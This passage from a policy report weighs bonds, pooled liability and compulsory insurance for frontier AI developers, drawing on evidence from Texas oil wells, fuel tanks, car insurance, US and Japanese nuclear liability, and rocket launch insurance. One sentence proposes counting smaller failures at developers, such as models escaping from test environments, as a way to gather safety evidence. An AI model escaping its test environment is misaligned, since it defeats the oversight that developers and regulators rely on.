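A smaller deposit would be affordable, but one equal to the expected annual harm, $200 million, would cover only a thousandth of the cost of the disaster.

The developer also cannot easily earn the money back by operating safely. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 99% if the annual risk is 0.1%, and still about 90% if the annual risk is 1%. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of which risk is correct, and the developer will have replaced its models many times in those ten years. Safety tests would be more informative, but the regulator would have to decide whether a model that behaved well in them would also behave well in use.

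Cornwell and Costanza (1994) tested flexible bonds with a computer game in which players ran a simulated firm. This is a reasonable way to study incentives, but the players did not have billions of dollars or their own companies at stake.

### What an AI developer's bond could secure

A bond would suit an AI developer better if it secured a specific task, as a coal bond does. For example, a developer that goes bankrupt may leave behind model weights that criminals or foreign governments want to steal. Someone will have to guard the weights, delete them or transfer them to another company. The regulator could estimate the cost of hiring a contractor for this and require a bond of that amount before the developer trains the model.

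The regulator could release the bond when inspectors confirm that the developer has deleted the weights, or when a buyer takes them over and posts its own bond. Deletion would be harder to check than a filled pit, because the developer might have kept a secret copy. A bond could also secure promised safety tests or monitoring after a model's release, with part of the money returned as the developer completes each stage.

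These bonds might be tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, which the large developers could easily afford. They would make a failing company more likely to finish its safety work, but they would not cover the damages from a disaster. A surety would be unlikely to guarantee those damages on its usual terms, because a disaster large enough to require a payout might also leave the developer unable to repay the surety. The surety would then bear the loss as an insurer does, and would find the risk just as hard to estimate.

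The coal bankruptcies also suggest that a regulator should be wary of a developer's own promise to pay, or of a captive insurer (the insurance equivalent of a self-bond) that holds little besides claims on its parent. Shares in the developer would be poor collateral for the same reason a coal mine is. If a major developer lost its guarantor, the government would have to choose, as Wyoming did, between ordering the company to stop, which might push it into bankruptcy, and letting it keep running its models without a bond. Ordering a stop would be especially hard for a government that used those models itself.

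## Oil wells, fuel tanks and cars: measured effects on behaviour

In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every company that operates oil or gas wells to post a bond for plugging them. An unplugged well can pollute groundwater and leak methane for years, and Texas had more than a thousand "orphan" wells whose operators had disappeared without plugging them. The law took effect for some companies up to a year before others, so its effects are easier to measure than those of the coal bonds.

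Texas operators renew their licences every year, in a month that the state regulator assigns. The bond requirement applied to renewals from March 2002, so a company due to renew in February could operate for another year without a bond, while one due in March needed a bond at once, although both faced the same oil price. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used these dates and the state's records of about 10,500 operators to measure the requirement's effects.

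### Which companies left

In its first year, the requirement raised the share of companies leaving the industry by 5.3 percentage points, from about 11% to 16% (95% confidence interval about 3 to 8 points). Most of the companies it pushed out were small, according to the exit rates in Boomhower's online appendix. These rates cover companies that were already producing before 1997, and each year starts in March.

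| Size of company | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002, as the rule took effect | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Shavell's model predicts this pattern, since a financial requirement first excludes the parties with the fewest assets. A national shock to the oil business probably does not explain the jump in exits, because neighbouring Louisiana had no similar jump. Using Louisiana as the comparison gives an effect of 7.5 points. The low exit rates in 2003 suggest that some companies had left only slightly earlier than they would have anyway, although rising oil prices also helped small operators survive.

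It is harder to tell whether the companies that left were the ones with unsafe wells. Texas accepted a $25,000 bond from an operator with up to ten wells. *Effects of Stricter Environmental Regulations on Resource Development* (Lange and Redlinger, 2018) reports that relatively small companies may pay a surety 15% to 20% of a bond's value each year, which would be $3,750 to $5,000 for a $25,000 bond. Companies in the smallest fifth typically had revenue of less than $27,000 a year, so some with safe wells may have left because they could not afford the bond.

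But the good wells mostly kept producing under new operators. The smallest 60% of companies transferred 12.8% of their better leases that year, compared with 3.9% in the surrounding years. Output at the smallest 80% of companies fell by about 5% when they became bonded, with a standard error of 1.7 points. Boomhower found that most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and it may have done more harm than it was worth.

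Small operators had political support. In 2003 Texas legislators considered a bill to repeal parts of the 2001 law. Supporters of the bill said it would protect small oil businesses, according to the Texas House Research Organization.

### Abandoned wells, pollution and care

Companies leaving the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month before the rule and about three a month afterwards. Among the smallest 80% of companies, the number of orphan wells per lease fell by 76%, with a 95% confidence interval that excludes a fall of less than about 40%. The estimated fall for all companies together is 65%, but this is much less certain.

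Boomhower counted wells still on the state's orphan list in 2014. The state had had more time to plug the older ones, so the count for the early years is probably too low and the true fall may be larger. But the "before" group includes companies that left rather than post a bond, so some of the later improvement may have occurred because the companies most likely to abandon wells had left.

Boomhower roughly estimates that each orphan well does $120,000 of damage, nearly all of it by polluting groundwater. At that rate, 13 fewer orphan wells a month would save about $19 million a year. A $25,000 bond for ten wells is far less than the harm they could do, but the state could plug and clean up a typical well for about $14,000. A small bond can prevent a much larger loss if it secures a cheap precaution. The bond would still not cover the cost of plugging all ten wells, and Texas is not unusual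 in this. Ho found in *Managing Environmental Liability* that bonds in 11 of 13 states were too small to cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well.

Companies also broke fewer rules while they were operating. Violations of water-protection rules per lease fell by about a quarter. Blowouts, in which a company loses control of a well, fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. The 51% estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 97%.

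Boomhower measured violations and blowouts from June 2001, when the law passed, rather than from March 2002, when operators first needed bonds. Operators may have cleaned up early because sureties charge less to companies with good records. Another change in mid-2001 could also have contributed, but Boomhower found that the other oil and gas rules Texas introduced in those two years were mainly procedural.

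*Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, attributes the fall in violations both to better practices and to the exit of small companies with the worst records. A rough calculation supports this. The rule pushed out about 7% of the smallest 80% of companies, and violations per lease in that group fell by 33%. Exit alone could explain the fall only if the companies that left had committed more than a third of the group's violations. These were the worst offenders, so their exit could explain a lot of the improvement, but some remaining companies probably became more careful too. Violations by large companies, which already had plenty to lose, did not change noticeably.

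In Shavell's model, a pure asset requirement does not make anyone more careful. The Texas requirement could make companies more careful, because a surety looks at a company's record as well as its finances.

### A second test in North Dakota

North Dakota raised its bond from $20,000 to $50,000 per well in April 2012. Lange and Redlinger compared wells there with wells just across the border in Montana, which did not raise its bond. The rock is similar on both sides, and Congress drew the border decades before anyone found oil there.

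They found no change in the number of wells drilled or in average output, but output fell by about 37% among the smallest quarter of operators. (Their text gives 0.5%, but the coefficient in their results is a logarithm.) The smallest operators also became more likely to leave the border area, by about four percentage points a month, though this estimate is only weakly significant. Both results depend on very few companies, as only seven of the smallest operators were producing on the North Dakota side in 2011.

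The bond may not have caused even these changes. On the same day, North Dakota stopped companies from leaving most drilling waste in open pits. Together, the new bond and waste rules added as much as $400,000 to the cost of a well. The extra $30,000 of bond would have cost at most about $6,000 a year, so the waste rule was probably the larger burden.

Accidents such as oil spills during drilling also fell in North Dakota, by about three for every 100 wells. But Lange and Redlinger had no accident data for Montana, and the waste rule alone could account for some of the drop. The study supports Boomhower's finding that small companies bear most of the effect, but adds little evidence on whether bonds make companies more careful. It also cites Kim and Oliver (2017), who found that higher bonds in Pennsylvania did reduce drilling for shale gas.

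### Fuel tanks: priced insurance against a flat fee

US petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, and old steel tanks rust and leak. Since the late 1980s, federal rules have required tank owners to prove that they can pay to clean up a leak and compensate anyone it harms. Owners may use a bond or a letter of credit, but most use private insurance or a state fund, according to EPA (2014). Private policies must cover at least $1 million per leak.

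The state funds charged every owner the same fee, typically $100 per tank each year, whether the tank was new or rusting. Most of the rest of their money came from a tax on petrol. Officials could refuse to pay for a leak if the owner had broken the technical rules, but were reluctant to because the pollution still had to be cleaned up.

Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. One large insurer's basic price ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. It gave discounts for better leak detectors and charged 10% to 20% more after a leak.

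By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and its tank owners had to buy private insurance from July 1995. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2009), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the two states and Indiana, which also kept its fund. Their data cover about 236,000 tanks from 1990 to 2003.

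| Leaks per 100 facilities per year | 1990–1994 | 1996–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, all facilities | 6.51 | 2.56 |
| Illinois, all facilities | 5.23 | 2.82 |
| Michigan, facilities open throughout | 8.08 | 3.51 |
| Illinois, facilities open throughout | 6.27 | 3.72 |
| Indiana, facilities open throughout | 6.04 | 3.84 |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal rules gave owners until the end of 1998 to protect old tanks against rust or close them. But Michigan's leak rate fell by about 1.5 leaks per 100 facilities more than Illinois's, which is 23% of Michigan's original rate. That difference amounts to roughly 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years and about $400 million less in clean-up costs.

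The share of facilities still operating fell by almost the same amount in both states, so Michigan did not reduce leaks by closing more petrol stations. The facilities that closed in Michigan had leaked more often than those that closed in Illinois, so the change may have helped to remove the worst ones. But leaks also fell faster at the Michigan facilities that stayed open, and their owners got rid of more old tanks. This fits Shavell's prediction that insurance makes people more careful if the insurer can see what precautions they take. An insurer can easily check a tank's age and number of walls.

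Yin and colleagues think it unlikely that owners with private insurance concealed leaks to keep their premiums down, because the fine was $11,000 a day and inspectors tested the ground whenever an owner removed a tank. Federal officials knew of only two concealed leaks during the period.

Michigan also started with more old tanks, so it had more to gain from the 1998 deadline. However, catching up cannot easily explain why its leak rate fell below Illinois's in most of the later years, even though the facilities that stayed open still had about 1.5 times as many tanks over 20 years old. The main uncertainty is that only one state changed its policy. The study's tiny standard errors allow only for mistakes in recording leaks, not for the possibility that something else happened in Michigan in the same year as the policy change.

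Because owners in every state had cover of some kind, the comparison measures the effect of charging for risk rather than of requiring cover. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) make the broader case for compulsory insurance in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* They also found that insurance reduced leaks, and argue that it saves regulators work. It is much easier for an official to check whether a petrol station has a policy than whether it maintains its tanks properly. But the insurer then has to inspect the tanks instead, so this helps if the insurer is better at inspecting or has more staff.

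### Cars: insurance that may reduce care

A car insurer knows a driver's age and past claims, but traditionally it could not see whether the driver was speeding on a particular night. Shavell's theory predicts that compulsory insurance can make people less careful when the insurer cannot observe how careful they are.

*The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) tested this with data from all 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Many states made car insurance compulsory during those years. A simple comparison of insurance and deaths could mislead, because people may buy more insurance where the roads are dangerous. Cohen and Dehejia therefore used instrumental variables, a method that tries to isolate the changes in insurance that have an outside cause, such as a new law.

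Research summarised in NBER's *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities* found that more insurance led to more traffic deaths. It also found that no-fault laws, which limit an injured person's right to sue the driver who caused a crash, raised deaths by about 6%, although the summary gives about 10%. The summary suggests that drivers with less to fear from a lawsuit may drive faster or buy older cars without airbags. They may also drive more, which is a change in activity rather than care. A yearly premium does little to discourage extra driving because it doesn't rise with each trip.

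The effect of compulsory insurance is a little surprising, because many of the people forced to buy a policy are judgment-proof and had little to lose without one. In theory, insurance should have a larger effect on drivers with more to lose, but many of them would have bought it anyway. The result also depends on the assumption that the new laws affected deaths only through insurance. If states changed their policing or speed limits at the same time, the effects of those changes could be wrongly attributed to insurance.

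*On the Road Again*, a later study covering 1982 to 2006, found that states that raised the minimum amount of required cover tended to have higher death rates afterwards. This is also consistent with moral hazard, but it is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the Texas study because no assigned date determined which drivers the change reached first.

Even if insurance does cause more crashes, that does not settle whether it should be compulsory. Cohen and Dehejia did not weigh the extra deaths against the benefits of insurance, such as compensating people who would otherwise have received nothing.

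### Applying the evidence to frontier AI

Researchers could measure these effects because the accidents were common and there were thousands of companies or millions of drivers to compare. Neither is true of frontier AI. If five developers each had a 0.1% chance per year of causing a disaster and compulsory insurance halved that risk, the chance of a decade without a disaster would rise only from about 95% to 97.5%, so nobody could tell from ten years of records whether the insurance had worked.

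An AI insurer could inspect how well a developer guards its model weights, but with so few accidents to learn from, it would not know how much to discount premiums for good security. If it charged every developer about the same, its policies would resemble Michigan's old state fund more than the private insurance that replaced it.

An insurer's incentive to limit harm also depends on whether the policy covers all of it. An average tank leak cost about $125,000 to clean up, so a $1 million policy usually covered the whole loss and the insurer had a reason to care about all of it. An insurer that sold a $20 billion policy would have little reason to care whether a precaution cut a disaster's losses from $200 billion to $60 billion, because it would pay the full $20 billion either way.

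Part of the benefit in Texas came from moving wells from very small operators to larger ones with better records. The leading AI developers are already large, and a $1 billion requirement would probably not exclude any of them. It might exclude a smaller competitor, but it is not clear that the larger developers are safer.

The evidence is more relevant to the many ordinary businesses that use AI agents, whose mistakes are likely to be smaller and more frequent. A government that required these businesses to carry insurance could phase in the rule by licence renewal date, as Texas did, and compare the businesses covered first with those not yet covered. It could also count smaller failures at frontier developers, such as models escaping from test environments. These counts would provide evidence without waiting for a disaster, but a developer might reduce such failures without making a catastrophe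 less likely.

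## Nuclear reactors: compulsory insurance topped up after an accident

If a large nuclear reactor in the United States has a serious accident, the owners of all the others may have to help pay for it. Congress created this system through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and later amendments, and has extended it to the end of 2065. Insurers could price fuel tank leaks from thousands of past cases, but severe reactor accidents are too rare to price that way. That makes nuclear insurance a closer model for AI disasters than the schemes for tanks, mines or tankers.

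### The two layers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, requires two layers of cover for every reactor of at least 100 megawatts, which includes all the country's commercial reactors. The first layer is a $500 million liability policy that the owner buys in advance for each site.

The second layer is a retrospective assessment. If an accident costs more than $500 million, the owner of each reactor must pay an equal share of the excess, up to $158 million per reactor. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements* (2026) also limits these payments to $24.7 million per reactor in a year.

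The second layer covers 95 reactors, including a closed one in California, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Together their owners would pay up to $15.0 billion, bringing the two layers to $15.5 billion. If a court finds that this may not be enough, each owner pays up to 5% more, raising the total to as much as $16.3 billion.

That total also caps liability. Congress has promised to review any accident whose damages exceed it and to take whatever action it thinks necessary, but the law does not specify where the money would come from, as the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) points out.

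Nobody sets money aside for the second layer, so it depends on whether the owners can pay after an accident. Each year an owner must provide evidence that it can. This can be a surety bond, a letter of credit, government securities held in escrow, or accounts showing that the company could raise the money within three months. The last option resembles a coal company's self-bond. If an owner fails to pay, the NRC can pay on its behalf, take a claim on all its property, and suspend or end its licence. The threat of losing the licence has the same weakness that Wyoming found with its coal mines, since a closed reactor earns nothing to pay the debt with.

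### A $5 billion accident and a $50 billion accident

The table shows who would pay for two accidents at a single reactor, counting legal costs as part of the loss.

| | $5bn accident | $50bn accident |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance on the damaged plant | $0.5bn | $0.5bn |
| Assessments on 95 reactors | $4.5bn | $15.0bn |
| 5% surcharge | None | $0.8bn |
| Unpaid unless Congress votes the money | None | $33.7bn |
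| Cost to the owner of each reactor | $47m | $166m |
| Time needed to collect the assessments | Just under 2 years | Just under 7 years |

Victims of the smaller accident would eventually recover all their losses, while victims of the larger one would slowly recover about a third. The two layers could supply at most $2.8 billion in the first year because of the annual limit on assessments. Victims also couldn't receive more than 15% of the money until a federal court approved a plan for distributing it.

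The limit could be higher for an accident at several reactors on one site. The Congressional Research Service calculates that it would be $47.8 billion for a release from three reactors, as at Fukushima in Japan, because each owner would owe three assessments.

The layers do much less to deter the owner of the damaged reactor. A company with one reactor would pay $47 million towards its own $5 billion accident, which is less than 1% of the harm and the same amount it would pay for an accident at someone else's reactor. If the accident cost $50 billion, the company would pay only $119 million more. It would lose its reactor either way, which is a strong reason to prevent accidents but a weak one to keep a bad accident from becoming a catastrophe. The same problem arises in Kim and Koh's model, where bankruptcy rather than a statutory cap limits what the company can lose. *The Price-Anderson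 Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress that the NRC commissioned, acknowledges a similar moral hazard when the government pays for losses above an owner's cover.

Critics call the cap a subsidy, since it spares owners the cost of the worst accidents. The subsidy's value depends on how likely those accidents are. Arceneaux and colleagues collected estimates of the worst accidents at five plants from the owners' licence applications. The costliest, at Fermi 2 in Michigan, would cause $57 billion of damage outside the plant and has a chance of roughly 1 in 140,000 a year. On those figures, the damage above the cap averages about $290,000 a year, which the plant could easily afford.

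But the world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and have had two disasters on the largest scale, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, which is about 1 per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the harm above the cap at Fermi 2 would average about $4 million a year. American reactors may well be safer than the world average, but their owners' estimates have never been properly tested.

### Why the market sets the first layer

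The Act sets the first layer at the "maximum amount available at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms from private sources", rather than a fixed sum. In 1957 electricity companies were wary of building reactors that could expose them to enormous lawsuits, and insurers had no accidents to learn from. The insurers pooled their money to offer $60 million, four times the most they had ever offered another American industry. A law requiring several hundred million dollars of private cover would have prevented the industry from starting. Congress required the $60 million and promised another $500 million of federal money.

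This rule avoids a confrontation like the one the Coast Guard had with the shipowners' clubs. The requirement falls or rises to match what insurers offer, so they cannot block a reactor by offering too little. In July 2023 the insurers told the NRC that they would raise their limit from $450 million to $500 million in January 2024, and the law required the NRC to raise the first layer to match, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Increases Required Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* (2023) explains.

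The drawback is that insurers decide how much cover the law requires, based on their own appetite for risk rather than the harm an accident could do. The first layer has not kept up with inflation. The original $60 million was worth more than $500 million in 2019 dollars, but the limit that year was $450 million. The increase to $500 million in 2024 did not close the gap, because prices had risen by more than a fifth since 2019.

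The growth came from the second layer, which Congress created in 1975. Each new reactor added a share from its owners, reducing the amount the government had promised to cover. In November 1982, when the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor, the private layers passed the original $560 million and the federal share disappeared. The pool can also shrink when reactors close. The United States had 110 operating reactors in 1996 and 94 in 2020, and each reactor that leaves the pool now reduces it by $158 million.

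Reactors under 100 megawatts, including some new designs, are not part of the second layer. Their total liability is limited to $560 million, and the government still pays any part of that amount that their insurance does not cover.

### The insurers and their prices

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurers, sells all the first-layer policies. In 2019 it had 23 members, each of which took an agreed share of the premiums and losses on every policy.

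Ordinary property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents. A member of the pool therefore knows roughly how much it could lose, because it will not also face claims for the same accident under thousands of its other policies. Insurers facing AI risks lack that assurance. The AI exclusions of 2026 could remove AI losses from ordinary policies, but matching the nuclear arrangement would also require a pool to cover those losses.

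The nuclear policy also covers suppliers, contractors and almost anyone else who might have contributed to an accident, so victims do not have to find out which company is insured. After a severe release of radioactive material, the insurer and the owner give up most of their legal defences, and victims need to prove only that the release harmed them.

The most serious American accident was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The insurers opened a claims office within 24 hours of the governor's advice to evacuate and advanced families money for living expenses. Some families later returned what they had not spent. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs, which was well within the first layer.

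In other cases, much of the money has gone on legal and other expenses. By the end of 2018 American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) had paid about $522 million over 243 alleged incidents, including some $371 million for these expenses. They come out of the same limit as compensation, and ANI says that $500 million limit covers the whole lifetime of a site. ANI can restore the cover after a claim, but does not have to.

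ANI sets premiums by judgment, because it has too few claims to set them statistically. It considers a reactor's type, size and containment, the people and property nearby, and its operating record. Size and location usually matter most. ANI compares each reactor's record with those of all the others and gives a credit or adds a charge based on the result.

The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. At $40 a megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor produces electricity worth almost that much in a day. Even a 50% discount on the premium would save the owner less than a one-day shutdown would lose, so an NRC order to close would hurt the owner far more than a higher premium.

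Refunds also give owners a small shared incentive to prevent accidents. ANI puts about three-quarters of each premium into a reserve for ten years and then returns some of it, depending on claims across the whole industry. Owners got back about 92% of the reserve premiums they paid in 2008. A careful owner's refund still shrinks if another plant has an accident, so the scheme does little to reward the safest owners.

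A second insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), covers the plants themselves. It is a mutual that the operators own. Since Three Mile Island, the NRC has required owners to hold at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged site, and only NEIL sells it. NEIL also took on 27% of the risk under ANI's liability policies in 2019, so operators bear part of the cost of one another's accidents even within the first layer.

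### Did insurance make reactors safer?

The best argument that compulsory insurance made reactors safer concerns inspections rather than prices. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) sends specialised engineers into plants and gives owners their reports and recommendations. Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that ANI's monopoly helps, because a competing insurer could copy its safety research without paying for it, or attract owners who disliked its demands. Neither can happen when there is one insurer and the law requires the cover. The risk is that nobody will correct a monopoly that overcharges or misjudges a danger.

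NEIL also has influence because it requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded after Three Mile Island to inspect plants and spread good practice. Trout cites Joseph Rees's 1996 book *Hostages of Each Other*, which found INPO very effective. After one company ignored warnings, INPO took them to the company's board and the NRC, and helped force out the chief executive and chief operating officer.

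That case also shows why it is hard to credit insurers. The NRC had already shut the plant, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, in 1987 after learning that operators slept on duty, and the company was losing money every day of the shutdown. The criticism came from INPO, and insurance was only one of the company's reasons for being a member.

American reactors have become much more reliable since 1979, with fewer emergency shutdowns and far more hours in operation. But the NRC tightened its rules, the industry created INPO and the operators formed NEIL within a few years of each other, so it is hard to tell how much insurance contributed. The changes applied to every plant, which left no uninsured reactors for comparison. INPO also keeps its evaluations of individual plants confidential, and nobody has been able to compare plants as Boomhower compared oil companies in Texas.

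Some evidence suggests that regulation did more than insurance to make reactors safer. Liability insurers had covered American reactors for two decades before Three Mile Island without preventing it. After Fukushima, the NRC ordered owners of similar reactors to install stronger vents and required all plants to monitor the water in their spent fuel pools. ANI followed the disaster closely and one of its members left, but Arceneaux and colleagues report that the disaster did not change premiums. ANI may have had good reason to think American plants were safer, and it supplied much of the report's account of insurance. Still, owners would have learned little from their premiums about the danger of a reactor losing all power, which the NRC's new rules addressed.

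Insurance probably helped somewhat, mainly by paying for extra inspectors and tying owners to INPO. There is no good estimate of how much.

### Japan's unlimited liability

Japan does not limit a reactor operator's liability, but requires cover of only ¥120 billion, or about $1.1 billion at 2019 exchange rates. The same requirement was in force in March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant. The Congressional Research Service puts damages to the public at more than $90 billion, so the required cover was little more than 1% of that amount. A broader estimate, which includes the cost of replacing lost electricity and damage to reputations, exceeds $200 billion.

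The state paid even the ¥120 billion, because private nuclear policies in Japan do not cover earthquakes and tsunamis and the government had agreed to cover them for a fee.

The operator, TEPCO, could not have paid the rest. The government created an institution to finance the compensation, with contributions from other companies that owned nuclear plants and up to ¥5 trillion in special government bonds (about $60 billion at the time). In return, TEPCO had to accept no upper limit on its payments, to cut its costs and to cooperate with an investigation of its management. In 2012 the state paid another ¥1 trillion for a controlling stake. Victims needed TEPCO to remain able to pay them, and much of eastern Japan needed its electricity.

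Japan in effect improvised a second layer after the accident. American owners know in advance that they may have to pay for an accident at someone else's reactor, so they have a reason to care how it is run. Japanese companies did not learn that they would have to contribute until it was too late to influence TEPCO.

In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers calculated that a tsunami of about 15 metres could reach the plant, but managers put off building defences against one. TEPCO had unlimited liability, so a disaster could cost its shareholders everything, and they did lose most of their money. The managers may have thought the calculation unrealistic, or expected the state to step in. Either way, the threat of losing the company was not enough to make TEPCO careful, just as it had not been enough for BP.

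Other countries combine the cap and the requirement differently. The table's figures for nuclear power plants come from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026), whose Czech and Russian entries date from 2017 and 2014.

| Country | Cap on the operator's liability | Cover the operator must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$1 billion | C$1 billion |
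| Czechia | CZK 8 billion | At least CZK 2 billion |
| Germany | None | €2.5 billion |
| Japan | None | ¥120 billion |
| Russia | None | No amount specified |

A government can require nuclear operators to carry insurance without capping their liability. Japan does this, as did Germany, which closed its last power reactors in 2023 and required more than twice as much cover as Japan. Canada caps liability at the amount operators must insure, and Czechia caps it at four times that amount.

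Suppose a company with one reactor and $10 billion of other assets causes a $20 billion accident. Under the American rules, victims would collect about $16.3 billion from the two layers, of which the company would pay $166 million. Under the Japanese rules without a rescue, victims would collect at most about $11 billion and the company would lose everything. The American system pays these victims more, but the Japanese one gives the company more reason to prevent the accident if it does not expect a rescue. A country could get both advantages by keeping the shared second layer and removing the cap, although owners and insurers would object that they could no longer predict their losses.

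### Ninety-five reactors and a handful of developers

Trout and Friedman have each drawn on the nuclear example to propose ways for AI developers to share liability or insurance. There are few developers, but they are so rich that their small number would not by itself rule this out. If six developers each promised to pay $10 billion after an accident, the pool would total $60 billion, almost four times the nuclear total. The developer responsible would pay a sixth of the bill, compared with a ninety-fifth in the nuclear pool, and its five rivals would have a much stronger reason to watch it than reactor owners have to watch each other.

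But a small pool depends heavily on each member. If the responsible developer went bankrupt, a sixth of the money would disappear, whereas the nuclear pool would lose about 1%. The other members might also struggle to pay. By May 2012 Japan had shut down all its reactors, so the companies helping to compensate TEPCO's victims were losing revenue from their own plants. If governments took every similar AI model offline after a disaster, Anthropic and OpenAI would owe their assessments just as their income stopped.

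The nuclear pool also relies on the NRC, which decides who must join, checks each year that they can pay, and can close a reactor whose owner refuses to pay. No American agency licenses frontier developers in this way, so a developer that disliked its assessment could fight it in court while continuing to sell its models.

Mutual inspection would be harder too. When American electricity companies founded INPO, most had regional monopolies and lost little by showing one another how they ran their plants. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival might learn how to make models more capable, not only safer. An independent inspector could reduce that problem. But developers share one of the motives that Trout thinks made INPO work, since a disaster at one company could turn the public against them all.

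The largest difference is that harm from an AI model is not concentrated around one site. A reactor accident can cause enormous damage, but most of it happens around the plant, so ANI can count the people and buildings within a given distance and charge more for a reactor near a city. The other owners' plants are usually far enough away to keep running and earning money to pay their assessments. If an attacker used an AI model to disable banks and power grids in 30 countries, the losses could reach the developers' own data centres and the insurers' investments in the same week, damaging the companies that were supposed to pay.

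## Rocket launches, trucks and driverless cars: how statutes set the amount

Before a company can launch a rocket from the United States, it must insure against the harm an accident could do to others. The government decides how much insurance each launch needs by simulating thousands of accidents. An American trucking company, by contrast, needs $750,000 of cover for ordinary freight, the same amount as in 1985. A law for frontier AI would also need a way to set the amount, but the methods used elsewhere are all hard to apply to AI.

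### Maximum probable loss

Under treaties from 1967 and 1972, a country that launches an object into space is liable for damage the object does to other countries. Partly for this reason, Congress in 1988 created a system that divides the cost of accidents between launch companies and the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025).

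The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, bases the required insurance on the "maximum probable loss". The eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* defines this as the greatest loss "reasonably expected to result" from the launch. A loss counts as reasonably expected if its probability is at least 1 in 10 million for losses to the public, or at least 1 in 100,000 for losses to government property and staff.

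A report to Congress by the FAA (2021) describes the calculation. A computer simulates failures at every stage of the flight, predicts where each piece of debris would land, and counts the casualties, meaning deaths and serious injuries. The FAA combines the probabilities of the simulated accidents to find the chance of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on. It values each casualty at $3 million and estimates property damage separately.

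The table shows the result for an invented launch, leaving out property damage.

| Casualties | Chance of at least this many | Cost at $3m each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | $3m |
| 10 | 1 in 1 million | $30m |
| 30 | 1 in 10 million | $90m |
| 300 | 1 in 100 million | $900m |

The FAA would require $90 million of insurance for this launch. The accident with 300 casualties is too unlikely to count, so the requirement would be the same if that accident could cause 3,000. The FAA warns applicants on its *Financial Responsibility* page that the maximum probable loss "is NOT the maximum possible loss".

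A modelled amount can vary with the danger of a particular activity. The FAA required $100 million of insurance for early test flights of SpaceX's Starship rocket and later raised this to $198 million, according to Wccftech's *SpaceX Starship Launch Insurance Requirement Jumps To $198 Million*. A company can reduce its requirement by launching from a more remote site, which gives it a small incentive to do so. But to predict how its choices will change the requirement, it needs to know how the FAA calculates the figure. An industry committee complained in the FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024) that the agency had refused it full access to a contractor's reports on the software used in the calculation.

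Two numbers turn the simulations into a dollar amount, and that amount is only as objective as the choice of those numbers. In 1996 the FAA considered a threshold of 1 in 1 million. It rejected that threshold because launches from government sites were so safe that no loss to the public would have been likely enough to meet it, and companies would have needed no liability insurance. It chose 1 in 10 million instead, to produce a "reasonable and measurable amount".

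The industry committee now wants the threshold moved to 1 in 1 million, which would cut the requirement in the example from $90 million to $30 million. It points out that about 1,000 American launches since 1986 have injured no uninvolved member of the public. That record is weak evidence about such small risks, because even if one launch in 5,000 hurt somebody, 1,000 launches would have an 82% chance of causing no injuries.

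The figure of $3 million per casualty dates from the 1980s, when juries often awarded about $1 million for a death in a transport accident. Researchers the FAA hired in 2015 suggested roughly doubling it. The committee opposed any increase, and the figure was still $3 million in 2024. Casualties account for most of the modelled losses, so doubling the figure would nearly double many requirements.

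### Who pays if a Starship launch goes wrong

The FAA's *Commercial Space Transportation License* (2024) for Starship's third test flight required $48 million of insurance for preparations on the ground and $500 million for the flight. If there were no property damage, $500 million would pay for about 167 casualties at $3 million each. But $500 million is the most that the law lets the FAA require for harm to the public, so the modelled loss may have been higher. Zafar's *SpaceX Gets FAA Starship Flight 9 Approval* reports that SpaceX needed $500 million for the ninth flight too, although the hazard area was almost twice as long as the eighth flight's.

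If claims exceed the required insurance, the government may pay the next $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars (roughly $4 billion in 2026), but only if Congress first approves a compensation plan and provides the money. The company is responsible for anything above that limit. A December 2024 defence bill moved the arrangement's expiry from September 2025 to September 2028, according to SpaceNews.

The table shows who would pay for three Starship accidents if Congress approved the money.

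| Loss to the public | Insurers | Government | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300m | $300m | None | None |
| $2bn | $500m | $1.5bn | None |
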